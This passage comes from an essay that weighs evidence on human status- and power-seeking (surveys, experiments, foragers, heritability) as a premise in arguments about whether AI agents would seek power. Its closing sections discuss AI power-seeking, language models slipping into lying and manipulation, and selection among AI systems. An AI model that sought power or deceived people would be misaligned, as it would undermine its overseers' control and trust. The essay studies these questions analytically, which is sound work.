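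Each of the four qualities was associated with higher status when considered alone. Durkee and colleagues then put all four into one statistical model to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. Ability and willingness to benefit others predicted status, with standardized effects between 0.28 and 0.60. Ability to harm had an effect of only 0.11 for men and 0.06 for women, and willingness to harm had almost no effect. On this account, strong men gain status mainly because their strength is useful to their friends.

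Most of the raters in the 14 countries were students, with an average age of about 23, and only Americans judged which traits were helpful or harmful. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich raise a more serious problem, which is that the question asked about "status and reputation", a phrase that brings respect to mind, and some translations used a word that means prestige. The ratings of benefit and harm also overlapped so much that the model could not separate them well. Zeng and colleagues report that dominance had an important role in a reanalysis, though a smaller one than prestige. Henrich has a stake in the outcome because he helped develop the theory of two routes to rank that Durkee and colleagues were criticizing, but the point about wording is a good one, since asking what improves a man's reputation is a poor way to find out whether people obey a bully.

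Intimidation looks more effective when researchers observe who gets their way. In one study that Zeng and colleagues describe, German children aged 8 to 11 played in pairs with a single attractive toy. Some got to play with it by helping and giving advice, others by pushing, grabbing and insulting, and the two methods worked equally well. In a survey of ethnographic records, coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59 percent of traditional societies. People who know one another also judge dominance and prestige separately, since their ratings of the two are usually almost uncorrelated.

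Durkee and colleagues are probably right about what earns respect, and Zeng and colleagues are probably right about what gets compliance. Neither result shows that many people want others to fear them. Anderson and colleagues write that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through intimidation.

### Men's rank and reproduction

In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (2016), von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies to test whether higher-status men had more offspring. They cite the review by Anderson and colleagues for the claim that status is a fundamental motive. That review was about respect, but von Rueden and Jaeggi measured status by physical strength and size, hunting ability, wealth and political influence. They acknowledge that only political influence comes close to status itself and that the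 others tend to bring status.

They found an overall effect of 0.19 for the link between status and reproduction in men, compared with 0.80 for the link between rank and mating success in other male primates. Both figures are Fisher's *z* values, equivalent to correlations of about 0.19 and 0.66. Status therefore statistically accounts for under 4 percent of the variation in men's reproduction, while rank accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in mating success in the other primates. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the human one also covers the survival of children and the age and health of wives.

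The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who tend gardens with simple tools and 0.18 for farmers. Von Rueden and Jaeggi had expected it to be weaker among foragers, many of whom discourage open ambition. The figure for herders was 0.29, but it rests on only 15 results and doesn't differ reliably from the others. The effect was also similar whether researchers had measured strength, hunting, wealth or influence. When Zeng and colleagues reanalysed only the data on surviving children, they found effects of 0.18 for strength, which they treat as a sign of dominance, and 0.30 for hunting, which they treat as a sign of prestige.

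These results cover only men and describe what rank brought to those who had it, so they are compatible with many men never having tried to rise. They add to premise 2 by showing that several quite different ways of standing out brought similar rewards. A man who pursued whatever his own society valued would therefore have done about as well as one who always relied on strength.

### From hunting to citation counts

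People seem to pursue whatever their society values. For example, sources of prestige are changing among the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a review of long-running fieldwork, men earn respect through leadership, oratory and hunting, but also through new skills for obtaining market goods and dealing with life in town. Anderson and colleagues add that Tsimane men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on visible luxuries such as watches and radios.

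Other groups have stranger markers of status. Chiefs on the Pacific Northwest coast competed for prestige by giving their possessions away. At one American company, all the vice presidents started with identical offices and one-pen desk sets. One of them moved up to a two-pen set, and within four days they all had three pens. In a university research group in the 1950s, status depended on technical skill and not on income. A surgeon who publishes papers may check how often other surgeons cite them.

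This variety matters because it shows that people seek status in situations their ancestors never met, and the argument can apply to AI agents in unfamiliar tasks only if striving extends that far. Since nobody could have inherited a liking for citations, either people have some general way of telling what others respect and direct their ambitions towards it, or they work out that citations lead to things they already want. A taste for status could have been narrower, like the taste for sugar, which new foods satisfy only by setting off old receptors. People would then have inherited a liking for particular signs of rank, such as physical strength or a large share of the meat, and would not care about a pen set.

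However, much about these situations is still familiar. The vice presidents had new pens, but they still had rivals who could envy or ignore them. A citation is a new way for one person to show respect for another. The evidence shows that people can learn an almost unlimited range of status markers as long as other people respond to them, but not that anyone would seek rank where nobody was watching.

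### When anything can count as status

With so many markers of status, researchers risk finding out what people want and then calling it status. Anderson and colleagues count generosity, violence, hard work, boasting, buying a hybrid car and refusing to ask for help as ways of pursuing or protecting status. They suggest that concern about fair treatment may also partly be concern about status. Some volunteers in the studies they review chose a low rank, and later experiments indicated that people do this when they believe the group expects it. That explanation may well be right, but it makes it hard to say how a person without the motive would behave.

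The review also doesn't always separate status clearly from dominance. In one study that it counts as evidence about status, army recruits ranked one another on dominance, and according to a footnote, it wasn't clear which of the two they had in mind.

Researchers can test a claim about status without this circularity by first establishing what a group respects and then predicting what its members will do. In one experiment, Anderson and other colleagues asked some people to imagine starting a job with good prospects of promotion. These people rated themselves higher than other participants rated themselves on skills that would impress business colleagues, such as critical thinking, but not on athletic or artistic ability. If they had become more boastful about everything, an interest in status would have explained little. When they wanted a supervisor's respect, Americans reported advertising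 their competence, for instance by displaying awards, while people in Latin America reported things like helping co-workers after hours. Such results are the best evidence that the desire for status is one motive with many local forms, though they don't show whether it is a single thing in the brain.

### Wealth and control over others

The evidence on wealth is less direct. Economists have found that many people would accept a lower income if everyone else's were lower still, and that people care more about how they compare with others in income and home size than in health or safety. Studies in England, Denmark and the United States found that people are more satisfied when they earn more than others nearby. Part of the appeal of money is evidently the standing it gives. But these studies measure how people compare incomes, not how hard they try to become rich or what they want the money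 for.

The evidence on control over other people goes against a strong reading of premise 2. Anderson and colleagues note that psychologists who study the desire for power treat it mainly as something that varies between people, since some seek power and others actively avoid it. In one study, some participants preferred being an assistant in an art gallery to being its owner. Anderson and colleagues don't know why status appeals so much more widely than power. They suggest that admiration may be more respectable to want, or that it may be safer to have, because people who resent a powerful person can band together to remove him.

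People who dislike having authority over others may still want power in the broad sense, which includes resources. The would-be gallery assistant, for example, may want savings and a secure contract. Even so, researchers have shown only the desire for respect to be nearly universal, and the argument about AI agents is about power. Respect and power are connected because groups tend to give influence and resources to the people they respect. Even if the surgeon had wanted only her colleagues' admiration, she might have ended up deciding which operations the hospital offers.

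## The limits of human ambition

Evidence that people seek power doesn't show how much power they want. A surgeon may be glad to run her department but have no wish to run the hospital, let alone the country. Thorstad therefore distinguishes wanting some power from wanting a catastrophic amount.

Three properties of a drive matter here, and they can vary independently. Breadth is the range of settings in which the drive appears. Strength is how much a person will give up to satisfy it. Its ceiling, if it has one, is the amount beyond which more has no value to the person. Thirst is broad, because people get thirsty almost anywhere, and when severe it overrides almost everything else, yet a litre or two of water ends it for hours. A collector's desire for stamps appears in very few settings and may be fairly weak, but it may have no ceiling.

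The difference between strength and a ceiling is clearest in a gamble. Let *x* be a person's wealth, *w* the strength of the desire for it and *c* the ceiling, and suppose that the value of wealth to this person is

V(*x*) = *w* × min(*x*, *c*)

where min(*x*, *c*) is the smaller of the two amounts. The person can have $10 million for certain, or a 1 percent chance of $100 billion and otherwise nothing. With a ceiling of $10 million, the gamble is worth a hundredth as much as the certain sum. With no ceiling, it is worth a hundred times as much. The value of *w* makes no difference to this choice, and matters only when the person must give up something else for the money, such as weekends or friends. Seizing power is usually a gamble too, since those who fail often lose everything they had. Someone with a low ceiling has little reason to try it, however strong the desire is below that ceiling.

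Many wants probably have no sharp ceiling. Each extra million may please a person less than the one before without ever becoming worthless.

### How much money is enough

Introductory economics textbooks commonly teach that human wants are unlimited. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this on 7,860 people across six continents. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and then chose one of eight imaginary lotteries to enter. The prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that all the lotteries had the same odds, so that nobody would choose a small prize to avoid the long hours, risks or crimes that a fortune might require.

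Respondents gave up nothing extra by choosing a larger prize, so even a very slight preference for more money was a reason to choose the $100 billion. The survey therefore tested whether people's desire for money has a ceiling, not how strong that desire is below it.

In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. The share who chose the top prize, $100 billion, ranged from 8 to 39 percent. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) describes two clusters of answers. Many people chose prizes between $1 million and $10 million and very few chose $1 billion, but the number rose again at the top prize. That pattern suggests that only some people have a limit to how much money they want, which an average would conceal.

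In Indonesia, 39 percent of respondents chose the top prize, compared with 32 percent in the United States, 11 percent in Russia and 8 percent in China. Most people in India and Russia wanted $1 million or less, while most Americans wanted at least €95 million, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. Economic development did not explain the differences. People chose the top prize more often in countries that put more emphasis on the group and accept inequality more readily, though China has both features and few people there chose it.

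Within countries, Bain and Bongiorno found that people with unlimited wants tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. Gender and education made no meaningful difference. People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would spend it on social problems, but most still planned to spend it on themselves. They ranked helping people no higher among their values than others did.

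Imaginary lotteries are weak evidence about what people would do with real money, and asking about an ideal life may encourage modest answers. But even if the answers are accurate, ten million dollars is far more than most people will ever own. Someone who wanted only that much could seek money in every job for a lifetime without reaching the limit, and would look just like someone whose desire had no limit. A drive can be both broad and limited, and the limit may not affect behaviour until the person becomes very rich.

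The amount that would satisfy people may also rise as they approach it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued this using an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. It asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people wanted about two more than they had, however much their incomes grew. Bain objects in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that Easterlin's analyses used selected parts of the data, such as one age group in one year, and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income even though the survey had recorded income.

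*Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) reanalysed the full survey and found that about a third of the 11,865 respondents had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. The survey listed only ten goods, which favours that result, because someone who owned all ten couldn't report wanting another. Its broader questions avoid this problem, and only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. But Bain notes that the proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. How much people want can evidently change, even if many of them have a limit at any given time.

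### Earning more than one can use

People may also go past a limit without noticing. In *Overearning* (2013), the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues tested whether people would work for more than they could use when they had no sensible reason to. Participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. They could press a key to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood, and enough interruptions earned them a chocolate. They knew from the start that they could eat their chocolates afterwards but could not take any away.

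Some participants earned a chocolate for every 20 noises they listened to. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that on average they earned 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3. They sat through about 214 noises, when 86 would have earned everything they ate. Other participants needed 120 noises for each chocolate and earned an average of 2.5, or about 300 noises' worth. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people worked until they were tired rather than until they had enough, and called this "mindless accumulation".

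To check whether participants enjoyed pressing the key, the researchers ran another version in which they told some people, after their twelfth chocolate, that they could earn no more. These people could still make the noise, but they made less of it than people without a limit and reported feeling happier, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

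Another experiment replaced the chocolates with jokes, and participants had to read all the jokes they earned within three minutes. The ideal number averaged 6.6. People who started straight away earned an average of 11.3, so they had to read too fast to enjoy them. Those asked beforehand to think about how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier.

This last result helps to reconcile Hsee's findings with the lottery survey, which also made people stop and think about how much they wanted. People can name a sensible limit when asked, but they may not think about it while they are earning. Hsee's team suggested that the habit of earning too much is left over from times when people gathered resources to survive and could hardly imagine having more than they needed. That would make it a heuristic of the kind the first premise describes, a rule to keep earning that needed no stopping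 point because scarcity limited how much people could gather. The experiments don't test this explanation, and the habit could equally come from years of paid work.

Overearning also varies between people and can weaken. *When enough is not enough* found more overearning among greedier people in a laboratory study of 153 participants. In a later study that tested participants twice, they overearned less the second time, but they still overearned. Hsee said only that it was "a possibility" that the results apply to real life. The experiments show that the limits on people's behaviour can be weaker than the limits on their wants, but a surplus of six chocolates is very weak evidence of how far anyone would go for a fortune.

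### Control over others and freedom from them

People can use money to be left alone, and many may want power for the same reason. In 2016, the social psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues reported nine studies of the desire for power, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. They distinguished influence, which is control over other people, from autonomy, which is freedom from other people's control. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence did not predict a greater desire for it. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

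*Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, by Leach, Weick and Lammers, describes two of these studies, with 205 people in the United States and 181 in India. Each person wrote about a memory of one kind of event: controlling others, having no control over others, being free of others' control, or being under it. They then rated how much influence and autonomy they had had at the time. Remembering one event is very different from pursuing a career, and people may prefer to present themselves as wanting freedom rather than power over others. But *It's All About Control*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar finding by M. Ena Inesi and colleagues, that people with plenty of choice did not strive as much for power.

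If people mainly want autonomy, their desire for power should have a limit. The surgeon who is tired of others setting her timetable will want enough authority to set it herself, but authority over the hospital's kitchens would add nothing to her autonomy. A senior position may also be a poor way to get autonomy. When Leach and colleagues combined several of these memory experiments, people felt no freer in events where they had controlled others than in events where they had not, though they felt much freer than people who recalled being controlled. Authority seems to help people escape someone else's control but add little freedom beyond that.

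But this limit on ambition depends on whether other people will leave one alone. A ruler with armed rivals may feel safe only after defeating all of them, and in that case would seek a great deal of control over others just to be autonomous.

Experiments with money suggest that Lammers's conclusion doesn't hold for everyone. Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, found that a substantial fraction of people accept lower pay in return for deciding what someone else earns. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, extended their design. Two players start with $12.30 each, and one of them can spend up to $2 to be able to change the other's earnings. If each dollar buys a change of up to $3 in either direction, for example, spending $1 lets her set her partner's earnings anywhere from $9.30 to $15.30. Her partner can do nothing to her in return, so her own freedom is not at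 stake.

Players often bought a wider range than they used. Many also spent as much in a second version of the game, where they could change only their partner's score in worthless points. Gidseg concludes that they liked having options over another person, regardless of how they used them. Twenty-eight percent of participants never used their power to reduce a partner's earnings, 10 percent never used it to increase them, and 37 percent did each at least once. The remaining 24 percent bought power at most once.

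*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) tested whether people would pay to make a choice even when they had no preference about the result. Participants chose between two ways of dividing points between two strangers. One division gave each stranger 2,000 points. The other gave 3,000 to one and less to the other, and the researchers varied the lower amount until the participant was indifferent between the two divisions. Participants could then pay to choose between those same divisions for two new strangers, or leave the choice to somebody else. Since they were indifferent to the result, chose in private and had nothing to gain, anyone who paid was paying for the choosing itself.

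Of 1,514 people in six countries, 41.4 percent paid to keep the right to decide, giving up an average of 8.2 percent of their stake. Another 39.8 percent would pay nothing either way, and 18.8 percent gave up money to avoid deciding. People who paid more also tended to favour authoritarian government and to care less about equality. Gidseg found hardly anyone who disliked power, perhaps because players in that game could decline to buy power but could not pay to avoid having it.

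These findings are compatible with autonomy being the main reason most people want power. A large minority also like deciding for others, but they give up little to do so. Neither experiment could find an upper limit on ambition, because the most anyone could obtain was a say over a few dollars or points.

### Bands that refuse to be ruled

Many foraging bands have no chief, and nobody in them can give orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this "an apparent anomaly", because African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies and so do humans in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. The phrase comes from his 1993 article, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*.

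Boehm's answer was that these bands still have a hierarchy, but a "reverse dominance hierarchy" in which the group acts together to control anyone who tries to control it. Teasing comes first. A !Kung man in southern Africa told the anthropologist Richard Lee that people there call a successful hunter's meat worthless. The blog post *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) quotes his explanation: "In this way we cool his heart and make him gentle." If teasing fails, the band shuns the offender. In Boehm's account, bands also abandoned men who tried to rule them, and in extreme cases killed them.

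Boehm thought that foragers without chiefs still have the ambition to rule, but that the group holds it down. Notes on his work from SIUE (Southern Illinois University Edwardsville) give his guiding maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." If the absence of chiefs instead meant that these people had no such ambition, Premise 2 would be in doubt, because people lived by foraging for most of our species' history.

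The sanctions are the best evidence for Boehm's view. People would hardly watch one another so closely for arrogance if nobody ever tried to take charge. Boehm (1999) makes this vigilance central to *Hierarchy in the Forest*, and a review in American Scientist describes subordinates who keep would-be dominant individuals in check "aggressively and vigilantly". Rulers also reappear in most settled farming societies, which would be surprising if foragers had lost the wish to rule. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that higher-status men had more children among foragers to about the same degree as among farmers, so high status still brought rewards.

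But the sanctions show only that some people try to dominate others. In a band of thirty, one persistent bully would be enough to keep everyone else alert, even if the rest only wanted to be left in peace. Growing up among people who mock boasting may also reduce ambition itself, not just its expression. Foragers also have few means of ruling. Nomads who store little food have no granary for a would-be chief to seize, and people who dislike his orders can camp somewhere else.

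Most likely, a few people in each band want to dominate, but most want to avoid being dominated, and they usually win because they are more numerous and can act together. This fits Lammers's finding about autonomy. It also means that a person's power is limited partly by other people. Boehm's bands kept their most ambitious members harmless without changing what those members wanted, so this limit lasts only as long as the others can enforce it.

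### Who would take control of humanity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from AI, has suggested that many people would take control of humanity if they safely could. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think so too. The claim is hard to test because everyone has always lived under restraints that make trying this dangerous. Most people never try to seize power, but most would fail and suffer for it if they did, so their inaction is poor evidence of what they want.

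"Many" is also vague. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, which is many by any ordinary standard, even if the other 99 percent would decline. Carlsmith's suggestion could be true in that sense and still be little evidence about a typical human mind.

Researchers have hardly studied directly whether people would take control of humanity if they could do so without risk. The lottery survey comes closest to offering people something without limit at no risk, and between 61 and 92 percent of people in each country turned down the largest prize. But taking control of humanity, unlike winning a lottery, would deprive everyone else of their say. Some people who would accept the money would refuse control on moral grounds, or because others would think less of them. Other people who care little for money might accept control in order to end war or poverty.

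Participants in the experiments on paying for power faced no danger, and those in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study chose in private. Under those conditions, about two in five paid to decide for strangers, which gives Carlsmith some support. But the strangers had no say in the outcome either way, so participants never had to take a decision away from the people it affected. Nearly one in five paid to avoid even this small responsibility.

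The careers of autocrats are the most vivid evidence about human ambition, but also the easiest to misread. They show that some people will pursue power over millions even when it does great harm to others, and that ruling one country doesn't always satisfy them, but they show very little about how common such people are. Suppose, as an invented example, that one adult in a thousand would seize total power given a safe chance. A country of 50 million adults would have 50,000 such people, and only one of them has to succeed for the country to have a dictator. Violent struggles for office also favour the people who want it most, so the winners are bound to be unusual.

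An autocrat who no longer enjoys ruling may still cling to office because a successor could imprison or kill him, so staying does not prove a limitless desire for power. A few autocrats have stepped down anyway. The Roman emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305, retired to a palace on the Adriatic and, according to a later Roman account, refused an invitation to return because he was proud of the cabbages he was growing. No ruler has had the choice that Carlsmith describes, because every ruler has had rivals and controlled only part of humanity.

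## The case for an inherited drive for status

For the comparison with machines, why people want power matters more than how far they would go to get it. If they want it mainly because natural selection gave them a drive for rank, much as it gave them a taste for sugar, then Premise 3, that their reasons would apply to capable minds in general, is false.

Natural selection could have favored a drive for status, since von Rueden and Jaeggi found that higher-status men had more children in nonindustrial societies. But that doesn't settle whether people inherit a desire for status or learn that status is useful. Steven Byrnes, in *Social status part 2/2*, illustrates the difference with cliffs. People keep away from the edge partly because they know what a fall would do to them and partly because they inherited a fear of heights. Either reason can be present without the other. People learn not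 to play with loaded guns even though nobody inherited a fear of them, and many people avoid large spiders that they know to be harmless.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies this to "leading", his word for getting one's way when people's wishes differ. Whoever leads gets to choose the food, the route and the topic of conversation. Because leading helps satisfy every other desire, people would want to lead even without an inborn drive to do so, and Byrnes doubts that they have one. But he strongly believes that inheritance plays a part, and proposes one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, both of which tend to put a person in charge. On this account, the surgeon inherited a wish to be admired by her colleagues, and that wish led to her control over the hospital's operations.

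### A reward for approval

Byrnes later decided that the wish to feel admired was one effect of a wider mechanism, which he named Approval Reward. He starts from the idea that the brain contains something like the reward function of a reinforcement learning system, an inborn rule that scores what happens to a person. Pain scores badly and eating when hungry scores well. The rule also scores dozens of other things, some of which concern other people.

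Approval Reward begins when a person notices someone else's attention. Suppose the surgeon, early in her career, notices her professor watching her operate. Her brain forms an impression of what he is feeling. She gets a reward if he seems pleased with her or with something connected to her, and a punishment if he seems disgusted. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also produces a reward for sympathy, when someone she likes is happy about something unrelated to her.

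The reward a person gets from approval depends partly on whether her brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, because an enemy's approval gives her no such pleasure. It also depends on a short burst of bodily arousal, which is triggered by eye contact and is greater when more is at stake. So a compliment from a surgeon she has admired for years pleases her much more than the same words from a stranger.

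The reward then spreads from real audiences to imagined ones, because thoughts can set it off as well as events. The surgeon gets a faint version of it when she finishes a neat row of stitches and pictures the professor seeing them. Byrnes suspects people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. For example, he says he rereads his own blog posts after someone important to him has praised them, apparently so he can imagine that person enjoying each paragraph. He thinks we sometimes call this kind of pleasure pride.

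People who find approval rewarding learn what earns it and plan accordingly, so they claim credit, avoid blame and try to be admired. They also follow the norms of those they look up to, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds rather than 40-year-olds. Byrnes thinks approval even shapes what people regard as their true selves. If the surgeon's friends admire ambition, she will probably think of the wish to publish as her own and the wish to go home early as a weakness. If they admired a quiet life instead, she might see the two wishes the other way round.

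Approval Reward fits the evidence on status well. It responds to other people's reactions, not to a fixed list of markers, which would explain why people can learn almost any marker of rank as long as others respond to it. It also suggests how people could strive when nobody is watching, because an imagined audience might be enough. Byrnes expects people to feel some reluctance, at least at first, about doing what a friend would dislike, even if they are certain that nobody will find out. He compares them to someone who is nervous about sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, despite knowing that the spider can't get out.

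The mechanism explains the pursuit of power less well. Byrnes thinks the wish to feel feared has a separate source in the brain, and he has said much less about it. A drive for approval can also hold ambition back, since colleagues tend to dislike someone who takes too much for herself.

Most of the anatomy is conjecture. Byrnes places the circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but nobody has found the groups of neurons that would register friends and enemies. He models them on hunger, where one known group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, another is active when it is full, and each inhibits the other. He also speculatively explains sociopathy as the result of unusually low bodily arousal, which weakens social rewards but not hunger. If researchers confirmed this, it would be good evidence that the wish for approval has its own mechanism in the brain and is not only learned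 as a way to get food and safety.

One of Byrnes's readers also noticed a gap in the theory. People punish norm-breakers, and Approval Reward explains this only if the punisher expects others to approve. But nobody would expect that until punishment was already common. Byrnes replied that quarrels came before this kind of punishment. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each gets angry with the other for spoiling her evening. Onlookers learn to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and showing anger at the right people then becomes a way to win approval. He admitted he had not worked out the first stage in detail.

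### Status as an abstract goal

Writers on AI safety often treat human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it gave them a desire for sex, which they now satisfy while using contraception. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, points out that the desire for status has lasted much better. To gain prestige by local standards, people spend decades on careers their ancestors could not have imagined.

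After many readers objected, Tyre narrowed the argument to dispute the claim that evolution can only make people like things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin, and so could never have made them want anything as abstract as fitness. Men's sexual tastes fit that claim, because learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. The desire for status doesn't seem to fit it, since Tyre could not list any sights or sounds that people want regardless of the prestige they bring, and people seek reputations on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

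Byrnes agrees that people plan for such things, but doubts that a single concept guides them. He imagines a boy, Bob, who wants to sit at the popular table at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star. An outsider can call both desires status-seeking, but Bob's brain only has to mark each imagined future as desirable. Bob may have no concept, even an unspoken one, that connects the two. Tyre replies that an unspoken concept seems likely because people seek prestige in such varied circumstances, but accepts that a collection of narrow adaptations should be the default hypothesis.

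Tyre also wondered whether status only seems to have survived the change of environment because we use the word for the parts of it that did survive. One reader thought so, arguing that if human genes had made people want slightly different things, we would have called those things status. The same reader said that learning that being groomed is a mark of rank in some primates had given them no new desire to be groomed.

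Another reader thought Tyre had shown only that people's motives draw on their understanding of the world and can support plans lasting years. The same is true of the motives for having children and for dressing to attract a partner. It would take more to show that the motives serve a single purpose, or that they match a target someone could have specified in advance, as biologists can specify fitness.

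These objections are strong, but they don't make the idea of status empty. Researchers who know what a group respects can predict what its members will boast about, so they aren't just labeling whatever people boast about as "status" after the fact. But such predictions can't show whether people want status itself or only the feeling that others approve of them.

People's responses to flattering chatbots might help show whether they want status itself or just the experience of being praised. A chatbot's praise doesn't raise a person's standing with anyone, so people who wanted status would have little use for it. Byrnes raises the possibility that everyone will become addicted to sycophantic digital friends. If that happened, the wish for approval would look less like the abstract goal that Tyre describes and more like the taste for sweetness, which saccharin can satisfy.

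### What heritability can show

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that inheritance plays a larger role in human values than shard theory allows. Shard theory holds that people learn their values from a few crude inborn rewards. Miller points out that genetic differences help explain why people differ in almost every value that researchers can measure reliably. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. For political values the figure is about 0.40. Miller's list of heritable traits also includes lifetime earnings, a preference for self-employment, and social dominance orientation, a liking for hierarchies in which some groups rank above others.

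Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have practically the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If *r*<sub>I</sub> is the correlation between identical twins and *r*<sub>F</sub> the correlation between fraternal twins, a simple estimate is

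*h*² = 2 × (*r*<sub>I</sub> − *r*<sub>F</sub>)

Suppose, with invented figures, that scores for ambition correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. The heritability of ambition is then 0.40.

We can't tell from this figure how genes affect ambition. Imagine a population in which nobody inherits any liking for rank, but people differ in their talent for public speaking, and genes account for 80 percent of those differences. Good speakers win promotions and learn that competing is worthwhile, and this accounts for half of the differences in ambition. The heritability of ambition is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40 again, even though everyone learned to be ambitious. Miller himself co-wrote a study on the heritability of talking and texting on mobile phones, and nobody thinks people inherited a drive to text.

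A trait can also be inborn without being very heritable. Genes give nearly everyone two hands, and most people with fewer lost one in an accident, so genetic differences explain little of the variation. If everybody inherited an equally strong desire for approval, its heritability would be zero. And since nearly every measurable trait is heritable, ambition would probably be heritable whether people inherit a drive for rank or learn to want rank.

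The twin studies suggest that growing up in the same family usually has little effect on adult traits, so parents who praise ambition probably don't account for much of the difference between ambitious and unambitious people. Byrnes relies partly on this research when he argues that personality differs within a culture mainly because inborn drives differ in strength. That would fit the experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, in which some people paid to decide for strangers and others paid to avoid it. But people could also learn ambition from teachers, friends and early successes, which differ even within one family. Byrnes allows that inborn dispositions may work through such experiences, as people try out ways of behaving and keep those that suit them.

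Miller also argues that genes could build a drive for something abstract. Shard theorists say that genes can't directly attach fear to a concept such as death, because the concept is learned and forms at no predictable place in the brain. Miller replies that genes don't need to locate anything in a finished brain, just as they don't need to inspect a finished spine. They build slightly different versions, and selection keeps the ones that work. This shows that complicated inherited drives are possible, but a learned concept may not develop in the same place in everyone, as a spine does. Approval Reward avoids this difficulty because it starts with inborn responses to things like eye contact in face-to-face encounters, and learning extends the reward from there.

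Babies seem to have some grasp of dominance before they can talk. In an experiment by Lotte Thomsen and colleagues (2011), babies watched a large and a small cartoon figure block each other's way. Those aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large figure gave way to the small one, which suggests this surprised them. But recognizing who will win is different from wanting to win, and babies might need to recognize it just to stay out of trouble. They may also have learned by 10 months that bigger people get their way.

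In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an inborn taste helps where people fail to understand what is good for them. Small children are in that position with approval, because they depend on other people's goodwill more than anyone but can hardly work out how a bad reputation would harm them years later. A child who enjoyed approval would seek it without having to work this out. Together with the evidence that people want respect in every region of the world, this makes an inborn sensitivity to approval likely. The case for an inborn drive for power over others is much weaker, because the desire for power varies widely and people have obvious practical reasons for it.

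### Machines without ancestors

If people want rank only because they inherited a drive for it, a machine without that inheritance has no reason to want it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say that it doesn't create a drive for domination any more than horns do. Intelligence evolved alongside a survival instinct in animals, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

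Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These few examples are enough to show that intelligence doesn't always come with a drive for dominance. They don't show what an intelligent planner without that drive would do if power helped with its task. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others argued publicly with LeCun and Zador about that question after LeCun shared the article, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

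Boudry takes a similar view in an essay for Human Progress. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who observes that intelligent agents need not become "ruthless conquistadors" and cites women as proof. Conquest may well be mostly a male habit, but Anderson and colleagues found no consistent difference between men and women in the desire for status, so the example does little to show that intelligence can exist without ambition in general. Boudry also concedes that women protect their lives and goals as firmly as anyone.

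A machine might also acquire human habits without having human ancestors. Boudry notes that language models learn from text by people who lie and manipulate, so they can slip into doing the same. He regards this as role-play rather than a sign of lasting motives, but still considers it reason enough not to give today's AI agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. An inherited wish for approval makes people ambitious, but Byrnes also credits it with making them helpful and deferential, so a machine without it could lack that restraint as well as the ambition.

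### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems undergo selection of their own, which contradicts an assumption of the argument from ancestry. He uses the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

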